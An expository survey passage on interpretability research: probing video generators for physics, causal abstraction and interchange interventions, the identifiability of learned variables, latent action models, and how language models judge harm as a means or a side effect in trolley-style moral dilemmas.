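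Esmati and colleagues averaged over all layers, which puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage because its early layers perform near chance. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* cites another comparison in which V-JEPA did better. On IntPhys 2, both generators and encoders scored only about 55 to 68 percent.

The finding suggests that some bad physics in generated clips comes from a failure to use stored information. But scoring a finished clip with a probe is an easier task than generating one. A viewer can notice that a ball has vanished without being able to calculate where it should have landed. Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time during generation. This changed the clips, but the researchers scored them with their probes, and a damaged clip might score as implausible for many reasons. They acknowledge that these experiments give only partial causal evidence.

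*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* tests larger generators for specific quantities. Probes could read the strength of gravity from the activations of all three models, but not from their input, even without noise. The information was concentrated at the object. Probes that used only the 1 to 2 percent of positions around it did better than probes that used the whole clip. In this respect, the generators resemble a physics engine more than V-JEPA 2 does. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could also reverse the way a ball rolled in the generated clip, which changed the model's prediction about the world. The paper shows this for the direction of rolling but not for gravity.

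Such signals can already improve generated video. Tang, Zhong and Ding (*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, 2026) trained a small network to judge plausibility from a generator's activations, then used it to discard poor clips before they were finished or to guide the rest. Guidance made clips from one model, CogVideoX-5B, substantially more consistent with physics without changing the model. But the small network learned from labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from the labels.

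### Fast red masses

*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a video model can learn physics and not always use it. The researchers trained a generator on clips of a mass bouncing on a spring, in which red masses always moved slowly and blue ones quickly. When shown the start of a clip in which a red mass moved quickly, the generator often continued with slow motion, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that video models rely heavily on colour. When the colour was between red and blue, it was more likely to continue the motion it had seen. It had therefore learned to extrapolate motion, but a strong colour cue could override this.

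To restore the fast motion, Wang and colleagues ran the generator on a blue mass with the same fast motion, subtracted the red run's activations from the blue run's, and added the difference to the red run. The recovery is the share of the frequency gap between the two runs that this edit closes.

If the red mass bounces at 2.6 radians per second, the blue one at 5.8 and the edited one at 5.5, the recovery is 0.91. A recovery between 0.75 and 1.25 counted as a success. Edits limited to four dimensions succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the full difference. A formula that used only the requested speed and the mass's last position and velocity succeeded 86 percent of the time. Beyond a certain layer of the network, all these edits stopped changing the clip, although their traces were still detectable.

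Wang and colleagues conclude that the correct motion was available to the generator but not used. The edit is weaker evidence for this than the test with intermediate colours. The two runs differed only in colour, so adding their difference may work partly by marking the mass as blue, and blue masses move quickly. Edits towards fast motion did turn the mass bluer in later frames. The edit can't be a colour change alone, because it also depends on the mass's position and velocity, but the generator seems to store colour and motion together, like the rain and umbrellas in the street example's "rainy scene" variable.

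Training order made a large difference. When the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Wan model directly on the red and blue clips, it continued the observed motion in only 9 percent of the cases where colour and motion conflicted. When they first trained it on grey masses, whose colour was unrelated to their speed, it did so in 81 percent. Ordinary footage rarely separates appearance from motion this cleanly. Wang and colleagues give the example of motorways, where cars usually move faster than on residential streets, so a model can predict a car's speed from the scenery without tracking the car's motion.

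## Whether a model's causal variables can be uniquely identified

The edit that sped up the red mass also turned it bluer, so the researchers may have changed a mixture of two variables instead of one. Activations alone are often not enough to tell, because many sets of variables can describe them equally well. Only some of those sets correctly predict what happens when someone changes one variable and leaves the others alone.

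### Two descriptions of the same water

Suppose that rain leaves r millimetres of water on the street and the cleaning truck leaves t. The number of umbrellas depends on r, and the wetness of the pavement on r + t. A network stores both amounts, but a researcher analysing its activations describes them with two other variables:

a = 0.8r + 0.6t and b = 0.8t − 0.6r.

These are the original axes, rotated by about 37 degrees. Since r = 0.8a − 0.6b and t = 0.6a + 0.8b, a and b predict umbrellas and wetness exactly as well as r and t do. If r and t vary independently and by the same amount, a has a correlation of 0.8 with the rain, and the researcher might well name it "rain".

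The mistake shows up when the researcher asks what would happen without rain. On a morning with r = 3 and t = 1, a is 3 and b is −1. The researcher sets a to 0 and leaves b at −1.

| | Rain | Truck | Water on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual morning | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rain set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a set to 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The researcher would predict a few umbrellas and a dry street. In fact there would be no umbrellas, and the street would still be wet from the truck.

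*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) defines identifiability as a provable guarantee that, with enough data, a method recovers the true variables up to harmless differences such as their order and scale. For example, rain can come first or second in the list and be measured in millimetres or inches, but rotating the axes is not harmless. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also describes a weaker guarantee, block-level identifiability, under which a method separates groups of variables but may mix the variables within each group. Such a method might separate the street's water from its traffic without separating the rain from the truck.

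### Testing a proposed causal model

One way to choose between descriptions is to propose a causal model and check whether the network behaves like it under interventions. If it does, the proposed model is a causal abstraction of the network.

A simple example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it answers "yes" when the two variables agree.

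Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for this task. In a simplified version, the four symbols x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and the first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and h₃ + h₄ encodes the second pair the same way. Later layers output "yes" if the two sums are equal.

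To test whether h₁ and h₂ together act as the variable for the first pair, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces h₁ and h₂ in the base run with their values from the source run. This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a causal model predicts the result.

| | Symbols | First pair | Second pair | h₁ to h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
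| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | same | different | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | different | same | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| Base after the interchange | – | different | different | 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes |

The proposed model and the network both output "yes", although the answer to each original input was "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which their answers match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the proposed model.

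Trained networks are rarely this tidy. One variable is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several variables. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a set of directions instead of a set of neurons. If the rows of the matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited activation is

h_new = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base).

The formula replaces the part of the base activation that lies along those directions with the same part of the source activation, and keeps the rest. For example, with two neurons and the direction (0.8, 0.6), a base activation of (1, 2) measures 2 along that direction and a source activation of (3, 1) measures 3, so the edit moves the base activation by 1 along the direction, to (1.8, 2.6). The search starts with random directions and adjusts them, without changing the network, until the edited network's answers match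 the proposed model's as often as possible. Researchers then measure how often the answers match on inputs they didn't use in the search.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect scores for two variables, one representing equality and the other representing whether one word entails another. But the researchers could split the entailment variable into parts that represented the identities of the two words, so the network may have stored the words rather than the relation between them. They could not split the equality variable this way. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network stores the variable as a single unit.

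### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

If these variables are part of how a network works, they should help predict what it does on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of their five tasks is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed causal model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit.

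The researchers found such variables with distributed alignment search on familiar prompts, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter. Changing the currency, for example from dollars to lira, lowered the model's accuracy on the price task from 96 to 91 percent. To predict which answers would be wrong, they copied a variable's activations from each new prompt into several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs then changed as the causal model predicted, the model had probably computed the variable properly for the new prompt too.

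The measure of success was the chance that a method ranked a correctly answered prompt above a wrongly answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. After the change of currency, the causal method scored 0.86, while the model's own confidence and a probe on the last word of the prompt both scored 0.63. On a task about who received an object, with people's names replaced by names from another language, the causal method scored 0.997 and confidence scored 0.77. The causal method was best in eight of the ten changed settings.

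This is good evidence that the search finds something the model relies on, because the researchers located the variables before they changed the prompts. It is weaker evidence that the variables are unique, since a mixture of variables could also predict mistakes. Some early-layer activations had high interchange scores but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

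### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A network could store a variable in a curved or otherwise complicated way, so a more flexible map from activations to variables might seem better. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

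- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The first three assumptions make the result possible. Since each input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm's variable should have. For every combination of values that an interchange could create, the map can also pick out an activation from which the network produces the required answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. The result covers only interventions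 that copy values from other inputs, which is also what researchers do in practice.

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem by finding matches even in networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, two people find something, one of them gives it to someone, and the network has to name the recipient. The proposed causal model has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia language models of every size they tried. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once that model was fully trained.

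The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of choosing which maps to allow between a network's internal states and causal variables. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow every map, they can find any variable they like. Probes involve the same unresolved trade-off.

One reply is to keep the maps linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that information a linear map can read is also easy for later parts of the network to use. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores in a non-linear form, although researchers have found such variables in small networks. They accept that the network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can find in it, because the map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But their main argument is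 that most of these algorithms explain little, because they don't help anyone predict what the network will do with new inputs.

An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this test. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the sentences used to fit the map. A map that captured the network's own variable for word order should have worked with any names. Testing on new kinds of input catches some false matches without requiring researchers to decide in advance how the network stores its variables.

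### False variables from linear maps

Linear maps reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an absurd rule of English, that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". If a language model has one direction that records a noun's gender without affecting verbs, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, a linear map can combine the two.

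For example, suppose the value along the gender direction is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both nouns are singular, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). An alignment search could choose the direction halfway between the two. An interchange along that direction from "woman" into "man" gives (0, 1), which changes the verb to "are". The reverse interchange gives (0, −3), which leaves the verb as "is". Both results fit the absurd rule, even though gender has no effect on verbs in the model.

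Two sentences about women would expose this mistake, because an interchange between them changes almost nothing and the model still writes "is" where the rule requires "are". Such a mistake is much harder to catch if the false algorithm gives the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers without a variable for the carry. If one direction happens to separate sums with a carry from sums without one, and another direction raises the answer by ten, combining the two directions could make the network appear to have a carry variable in every test.

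The researchers found false variables of this kind in practice, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Checking that edited activations stay within their normal range may not reveal the problem, because the direction that controls the output is active in normal operation. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary for a causal variable but not sufficient. A further check is whether the network itself passes information from the direction that separates the inputs to the one that controls the output.

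*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that several algorithms can fit the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't by itself determine where the network stores each variable. The match must also assign each variable to a separate part of the network.

### Finding variables without proposing them first

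A causal abstraction test needs a proposed model, and nobody can write one down for all the text on the internet. In causal representation learning, researchers instead try to recover hidden variables, and often their causal graph, from the data. This is impossible without further assumptions, for the same reason that r and t can't be told apart from a and b. The methods therefore rely on extra information, such as pairs of examples, the order of events, or labels that describe the conditions. Recent work applies them to trained networks without changing the networks' parameters.

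The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues uses pairs of texts that differ in only some respects. For example, descriptions of two round frames might differ in colour, texture and attractiveness. The differences don't need to be labelled. The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and is designed to explain the result with as few changed concepts as possible.

The street example shows why this can work. If two descriptions differ only by 3 millimetres of rain, the difference in r and t is (3, 0), so only one variable changes. In the rotated variables the difference is (2.4, −1.8), so both change. A method that selects for fewer changes will therefore choose the original variables. This fails if rain and truck always change together, because both sets of variables then usually show two changes.

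Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the varying concepts up to order and scale if, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged change every other concept between them. The activations must also be a weighted sum of the concepts, with no more varying concepts than dimensions. Without the preference for few changes, the method would recover the varying concepts only up to a linear mixture, which could include a rotation.

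In tests on several collections of real text and activations from different language models, the method often did better than standard sparse autoencoders, which learn features without paired examples. But the tests measured how well each method predicted the activations of an altered text. These activations came from the end of the network, so the results don't show that earlier layers use the concepts to work out an answer. The method also has no causal graph, so it could separate rain from umbrellas without revealing which affects the other.

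### Using time to find the arrows

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of words to recover a graph as well. In the simplest version of their model, the activations x at word t come from hidden variables z:

x(t) = Az(t),
z(t) = Bz(t−1) + Mz(t) + noise.

The matrix B contains the effects of the previous word's variables, and M the effects of variables on each other at the same word.

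Measurements over time can also rule out rotated axes. Suppose each day's rain is 0.9 times the previous day's plus noise, the truck's water is 0.1 times the previous day's plus noise, and neither affects the other. In the rotated variables, however, a is about 0.61 times the previous day's a minus 0.38 times the previous day's b, which looks like an effect of b on a. A method that penalizes extra causal arrows will therefore choose rain and truck. Song and colleagues also avoid the usual assumption of Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise looks the same after a rotation.

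The guarantee requires the past to affect the variables in enough different ways and the connections between variables to be sparse. Recovering the graph also requires that any two variables linked at the same word have different sets of past causes. In simulations with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Two earlier methods could not scale beyond about 200 and 16 dimensions, respectively.

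There is much less evidence from real text. In court documents that often begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED", the effect of the first word's variable on the second's was 20 times the typical effect. The same ratio was 0.5 in a regression on features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The difference was smaller for emails, where the ratios were 2.7 and 0.7. In the language model Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues also found an arrow from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that tend to follow them, but there was no known graph to check it against.

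The guarantee assumes that the variables can be recovered exactly from the activations, but most of these examples used 3,072 variables for activations with 768 dimensions. The arrows also connect features of text. The word "appeal" may be a good sign that "uphold" will follow, but an appeal doesn't cause a court to uphold the earlier decision.

### Variables behind a video

Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) apply a similar approach to video in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*. They keep a video generator fixed and train a small network to turn its activations into variables. They use time or labels, such as the commands given to a robot, as extra information. In the street example, a season label could help if rainfall varies more in winter and the truck's water doesn't, as long as the truck's water varies separately with another label.

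If the labels affect the variables in enough different ways, and other assumptions about the data hold, the method recovers each variable, though possibly in a different order and with a reversible change of scale. It also preserves the causal arrows from one moment to the next. The table shows results for one version of the method. The first column is the share of variance in the true state that the learned variables together explain. The second is the average correlation between each true variable and its best single match among the learned variables. The last is the F1 score for the graph.

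| | All variables together | Single variables | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling body | 0.998 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Robots | 1.000 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Walking robot | 1.000 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The learned variables contain nearly all the information about the state, but they don't match the true variables one by one. Mixing could explain this, since rotating r and t by 45 degrees would give a similar pattern, with a score of 1 in the first column and 0.71 in the second. Nonlinear rescaling, which the guarantee allows, could also explain it because it lowers the correlation too. For example, a normally distributed variable has a correlation of only 0.77 with its own cube.

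The perfect graph for the falling body is less impressive because, before drawing the graphs, Sandilya and colleagues matched the learned variables to the known physical ones and specified how many causes each variable had. Neither step is possible for an open-ended language or video model. In a further test, they changed the commands given to the simulated walking robot. Predictions based on the learned variables got the direction of the response right but underestimated its immediate size.

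All the videos were simulated, and the researchers trained the generator on those same videos before freezing it. The results therefore don't show that the method would work on a general video generator trained on ordinary footage. Li, Sun and colleagues found another practical difficulty in simulated scenes, where the benefit of causal assumptions depended strongly on the training task used with them.

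### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions would reveal it and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. Applied to the street, their advice would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Rain is readable from this layer | A probe that works on new passages |
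| Changing these activations changes predictions about the street | Edits, with their average effect on a stated set of passages |
| The model needs this variable to predict a wet street | Removing the variable from individual passages, with a clear account of what stays fixed |
| This is the only variable that does the job | Tests that rule out other routes through the network |
| This variable stands for rain and nothing else | Data in which rain varies separately from everything else, and assumptions that make the variable identifiable |

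Some counterfactual questions are easier to answer about networks than about people, because researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same input but can't return a patient to the moment before taking a drug. It is still hard to decide what to hold fixed, since later layers may compensate for whatever the researchers remove.

Joshi and colleagues compared claims with evidence in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the 186 claims to mean more than the experiments supported. That share depends on how one reads common verbs. For example, Joshi and colleagues counted "encodes" as a strong causal claim, but some researchers may mean only that the variable can be decoded with a probe.

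How precisely researchers need to identify a variable depends on what they want to do with it. A linear mixture of variables is enough to sort passages into rainy and dry. Steering a model towards rain may require only a group of dimensions specific to rain, even if nobody can say what each dimension represents. A causal graph with separate nodes for rain and umbrellas needs at least one such group for each. To find these groups in a language model, researchers need texts in which people carry umbrellas without rain and go without them when it rains. They then need to check that editing either group leaves the other unchanged in stories unlike those used to find the groups.

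## Reading out actions, effects, means and side effects

Two actions can have the same results but differ in how the harm relates to the benefit. The harm is a means if the benefit depends on it, and a side effect if the benefit would occur without it. This difference is in the arrows of the causal graph, so to read it out of a model, researchers would need separate variables for the action, the harm and the benefit, and evidence of how the three are connected.

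### Two trolley cases

An action-and-effect graph is the graph of a structural causal model with one variable for the agent's action and others for the outcomes. The model's equations show what would have happened if the agent had not acted, which separates the action's effects from outcomes that would have happened anyway.

Moral philosophers often use a pair of examples in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. At the switch, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will hit one man. On the footbridge, there is no side track, and the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man onto the rails, where his body will stop the trolley. Let Act be true if the bystander throws the switch or pushes the man, One if the trolley hits the one man, and Five if it hits the five. The equations are:

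Switch: One = Act; Five = not Act.

Footbridge: One = Act; Five = not One.

| | Switch: one man | Switch: the five | Footbridge: one man | Footbridge: the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander does nothing | safe | hit | safe | hit |
| Bystander acts | hit | safe | hit | safe |
| Bystander acts, One set to false | safe | safe | safe | hit |

The two cases are identical in the first two rows, so someone who knew every result of acting and of not acting still couldn't tell them apart. The third row comes from intervening on the harm while keeping the action fixed. In the switch case, if the man steps off the side track in time, the five are still safe, so his death in the original case is a side effect. In the footbridge case, if the man lands beside the rails, the trolley runs on and hits the five, so his death in the original case is a means. Tests such as What-If World, which change an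 action and check the outcome, cover only the first two rows.

The result also depends on how finely the graph divides up the harm. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley. If the graph had a separate node for whether he dies, setting that node to false would leave him injured on the rails and the five still safe. His death would then count as a side effect of the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Anyone who reads a graph out of a network would have to decide which variable counts as the harm.

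Backups cause a different problem. Suppose the trolley has an automatic brake that engages just after the footbridge if nothing has stopped it by then. If One is set to false, the brake saves the five, so the test wrongly classifies the man's death as a side effect even though his body stopped the trolley. The usual remedy is to hold the brake at its actual value, "not engaged", while changing One. This requires the graph to have nodes for things that could have happened but didn't.

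### Why intention needs more than the graph

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about when someone may do something that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as conditions that a computer could check:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold.
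3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have been in a situation that required the action.

They translated the first four conditions into formal logic and ran a theorem prover on both trolley cases, with two people on the main track instead of five. Each death counted as −1 and the threshold was 0.5. Throwing the switch met all four conditions, while pushing the man failed only the fourth. They left the fifth condition for later work because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning about what the agent would prefer.

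Their test for a means differs slightly from setting One to false. It removes every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good outcome still follows. This works for the trolleys, but they acknowledge that it becomes unintuitive when the two events share an object. If someone hits a window with a bat, removing the things involved also removes the window, so it can no longer break. Intervening on a single variable avoids this problem by leaving everything else in place.

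The third condition concerns what the agent intends, which a graph of outcomes doesn't show. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so its action violates the doctrine while the other car's does not. The actions, the outcomes and the arrows between them are the same in both cases, but the cars would choose differently in other situations. If there were an empty lane, the car that likes killing dogs would presumably still hit the dog, while the other would take the lane. To represent this difference, the graph has to include what led the agent to choose its action.

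A harm can also be a causal means to an agent's goal without being intended. In a third trolley case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley fails to reach them only because it hits a man on the loop. By the test above, hitting him is a means, but many people think throwing the switch is permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect for such cases, which allows an action that depends on a harm as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

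In the simulations, the researchers supplied the intentions by telling the program that the agent ought to save the two people and believed it ought to, from which the logic derived the intention. They also argue that one can't infer intentions from what an agent values, since most people would value winning a million dollars but don't intend to, because they know it is out of reach. They consider it impossible to verify a system's intentions from its inputs and actions alone. Asking the system what it intends would mean trusting its answer. Reading the intention from its activations would avoid this problem, if researchers could find it there.

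### Finding the action in a video

A story usually states who did what, but in a video researchers have to infer the action from the frames. Latent action models are the main attempt to do this without labels. They consist of two networks. The first takes two successive frames and produces a short code. The second reconstructs the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code. The code is too short to hold a whole picture, so it should record what the second network can't predict from the earlier frame, which developers hope is the action. They use the codes to train robots on unlabelled video and to let users control generated scenes.

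Other things also change between frames. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied a simplified version in which both networks are linear and each new frame is a sum,

o′ = o + q + ε,

where o is the current frame, q the change the agent causes and ε every other change. If neither change depends on the current frame, training such a model is equivalent to principal component analysis of q + ε, which finds the directions that vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, whoever or whatever causes them.

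For example, suppose a robot arm's movement has a variance of 1, a tree swaying behind it has a variance of 4, and the code is a single number. A code that records the arm leaves an average squared error of 4, and one that records the tree leaves an error of 1, so training will favour the tree. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The code captured the agent's actions first when other agents' movements were half as large as the agent's own, but it captured the other agents first when their movements were twice as large, and no code length excluded them. Independent noise spread evenly over the whole frame did little harm.

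The code can also miss an action that is too predictable. If everyone who sees a trolley heading for five people throws the switch, the second network can learn that trolleys turn away in such scenes, and the code need not record that anyone threw the switch. In the simulations, the more predictable the actions were from the current frame, the less information the code contained about them. This is a problem for ordinary footage, where people usually act for reasons the camera can see. Zhang and colleagues recommend data with more random behaviour, as in the taxi and Othello experiments. Labelling the actions in just 1 percent of the data also helped keep other agents' behaviour out of the code.

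A follow-up, *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, May 2026), identifies another way for the background to get into the code. An unpredictable change in the background is visible only in the later frame, so the second network can reconstruct it only if the code includes it. Lee, Cho and colleagues prove that, in the linear version and with enough variation in the background, every solution that minimises the training error puts some information about these changes into the code.

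One experiment tested LAPA, an existing latent action model, on robot videos edited to show a different robot making the same movement. LAPA computed a code from an original frame and the later frame of the edited video, and its second network then used that code to predict what followed the original frame. A code that contained only the movement would have produced the original robot in its new position, but the result looked more like the other robot. It matched the original video's next frame 7.3 decibels worse than a normal reconstruction did, or roughly five times the squared error. It matched the edited frame only 1.9 decibels worse than a normal reconstruction of the edited video did, or about one and a half times the squared error.

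This shows that the code can carry a robot's appearance. It is weaker evidence of how much appearance the code carries in normal use, because one robot never turns into another between two frames of a real video, and when it seems to, the robot's appearance is the largest change. Lee and colleagues also found similar leakage in simpler settings without such a mismatch, and showed several ways to reduce it. One is to start from image features that respond less to the background. Another is to require the code from one version of a scene to work in a second version where the action is the same but the background is different. A third is to train the code to predict something that depends little on the background, such as action labels or the direction in which each part of the picture moves.

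### When the action is identifiable

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives conditions under which the code must match the true actions. The method chooses from a limited number of codes, at least as many as there are actions, and the training objective includes a penalty for uncertainty about which code to use. The proof makes these assumptions about the data:

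- There is a fixed list of possible actions. The current frame and the action fully determine the next frame, and a small change in the current frame never makes the next one jump.
- Two different actions never lead from the same frame to the same next frame.
- The frames in which people take a given action form one connected region.
- For any two actions, these regions overlap.

With unlimited data, each action then gets its own code, which has the same meaning in every frame.

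The last two assumptions rule out codes whose meaning changes with the scene. Suppose all the footage of a switch was shot in either broad daylight or complete darkness. Code 1 could then mean "throw the switch" by day and "leave it alone" by night, and the reconstructions would still be perfect. Footage from dusk would connect the two sets of scenes and force the code to keep one meaning. If people always do the same thing in the same situation, the scenes for different actions don't overlap, and the code may not distinguish between the actions at all.

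The first assumption excludes the problem studied by Zhang, Lee and their colleagues. The background can move if the current frame determines how it will move, but a tree in gusty wind violates this assumption. The second assumption fails whenever different actions look alike, such as leaning on a locked door and trying to push it open. The theorem is therefore more useful for designing datasets than for deciding whether a model trained on ordinary video has found the actions.

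Even a perfectly identified code would not be enough to define an action node. In a scene with several people, the footage doesn't show whose movement is the action and whose is part of the background. How much a code covers also depends on the time between frames. The hand on the lever and the turning trolley get different codes if the frames are a tenth of a second apart, but if they are five seconds apart, a single code may cover the push, the fall and the collision, and the action and the harm would be one node.

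### Stories in which harm is a means

Research on language models has mostly asked for the judgment that should depend on the graph, without reading out the graph itself. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected stories from published psychology experiments, including 62 moral dilemmas, and asked 25 people per dilemma whether the action was permissible. The dilemmas differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent uses personal force, and in two other respects. For each factor, the paper computed the difference in the share of "yes" answers between stories with one value and stories with the other. For example, if people approved of the action in 55 percent of stories with a side effect and 40 percent of those with a means, the difference would be 0.15.

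People generally find an action more permissible when the harm is a side effect than when it is a means to the goal. None of the models tested, the latest being GPT-4, showed a clear preference like this. This is weak evidence that they ignored the distinction, because the test had only 62 stories. If the stories were evenly split between the two types and a model answered each with a plain "yes" or "no", its rates of "yes" answers for the two types would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to stand out from chance.

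A second test by Nie and colleagues examines knowledge of the causal graph more directly. They gave GPT-3.5 the relevant passage of a story and asked whether the harm was a means or a side effect. It was right 57.9 percent of the time, below the 62.5 percent it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. It did better at recognising whether the harm was avoidable, scoring 72.1 percent against 54.2 percent for the more common answer. At least for this early model, the question about the agent's action was easier than the question about how the harm and the benefit were connected.

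Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn causal graphs into stories. When the harm is a means, the graph shows the action causing the harm and the harm causing the benefit. When the harm is a side effect, the action causes the harm and the benefit separately. Each of the 50 scenarios has eight versions, which also vary whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

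One hundred people rated ten of the scenarios for whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The table gives the estimated differences between their ratings, with 95 percent credible intervals.

| People's ratings | Permissible | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
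| Causing minus not preventing | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People's judgments depended more on whether the harm was avoidable than on whether it was a means. In the last row, people rated causing a harm as slightly more permissible than failing to prevent it. Fränken and colleagues had predicted the opposite and describe the difference as not credible, although the interval for permissibility excludes zero.

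For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the paper reports the direction of the effects but not matching estimates. Both models rated an action as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means or was avoidable. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63, but their intention ratings correlated at only 0.30. The models often declined to judge intention or gave it the lowest possible rating.

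Both studies tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a change in the model can't explain why only the second found an effect of means. The wording of the stories might explain it. In one generated story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, and "as a means to" improving its facilities, the renovation requires temporarily closing a popular space. A model could respond to that phrase without working out what depends on what. GPT-4 also wrote the stories it was tested on, and it could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it had to write both at once.

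The park story also fails the counterfactual test. The harm is that residents lose the space and are disappointed. If everyone were on holiday during the work, nobody would be disappointed and the park would still improve, so the disappointment is a side effect and only the closure is a means. This is the problem of closeness again, and it may be one reason the effect on people's ratings was so small. Fränken and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as readers assuming that someone else would have renovated the park if Noor had not.

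All these models are long out of date, so their results may not hold for current ones. But the criticisms of the stories apply to any model tested on them.

### Good and bad side effects

People's judgments of intention also depend on whether a side effect is good or bad, which isn't in the causal graph. They are more likely to call a bad side effect intentional than a good one, even when the agent knew about it and didn't care in both cases. This is called the Knobe effect. In one study, people rated how intentional side effects were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 7.62 for bad ones and 4.47 for good ones.

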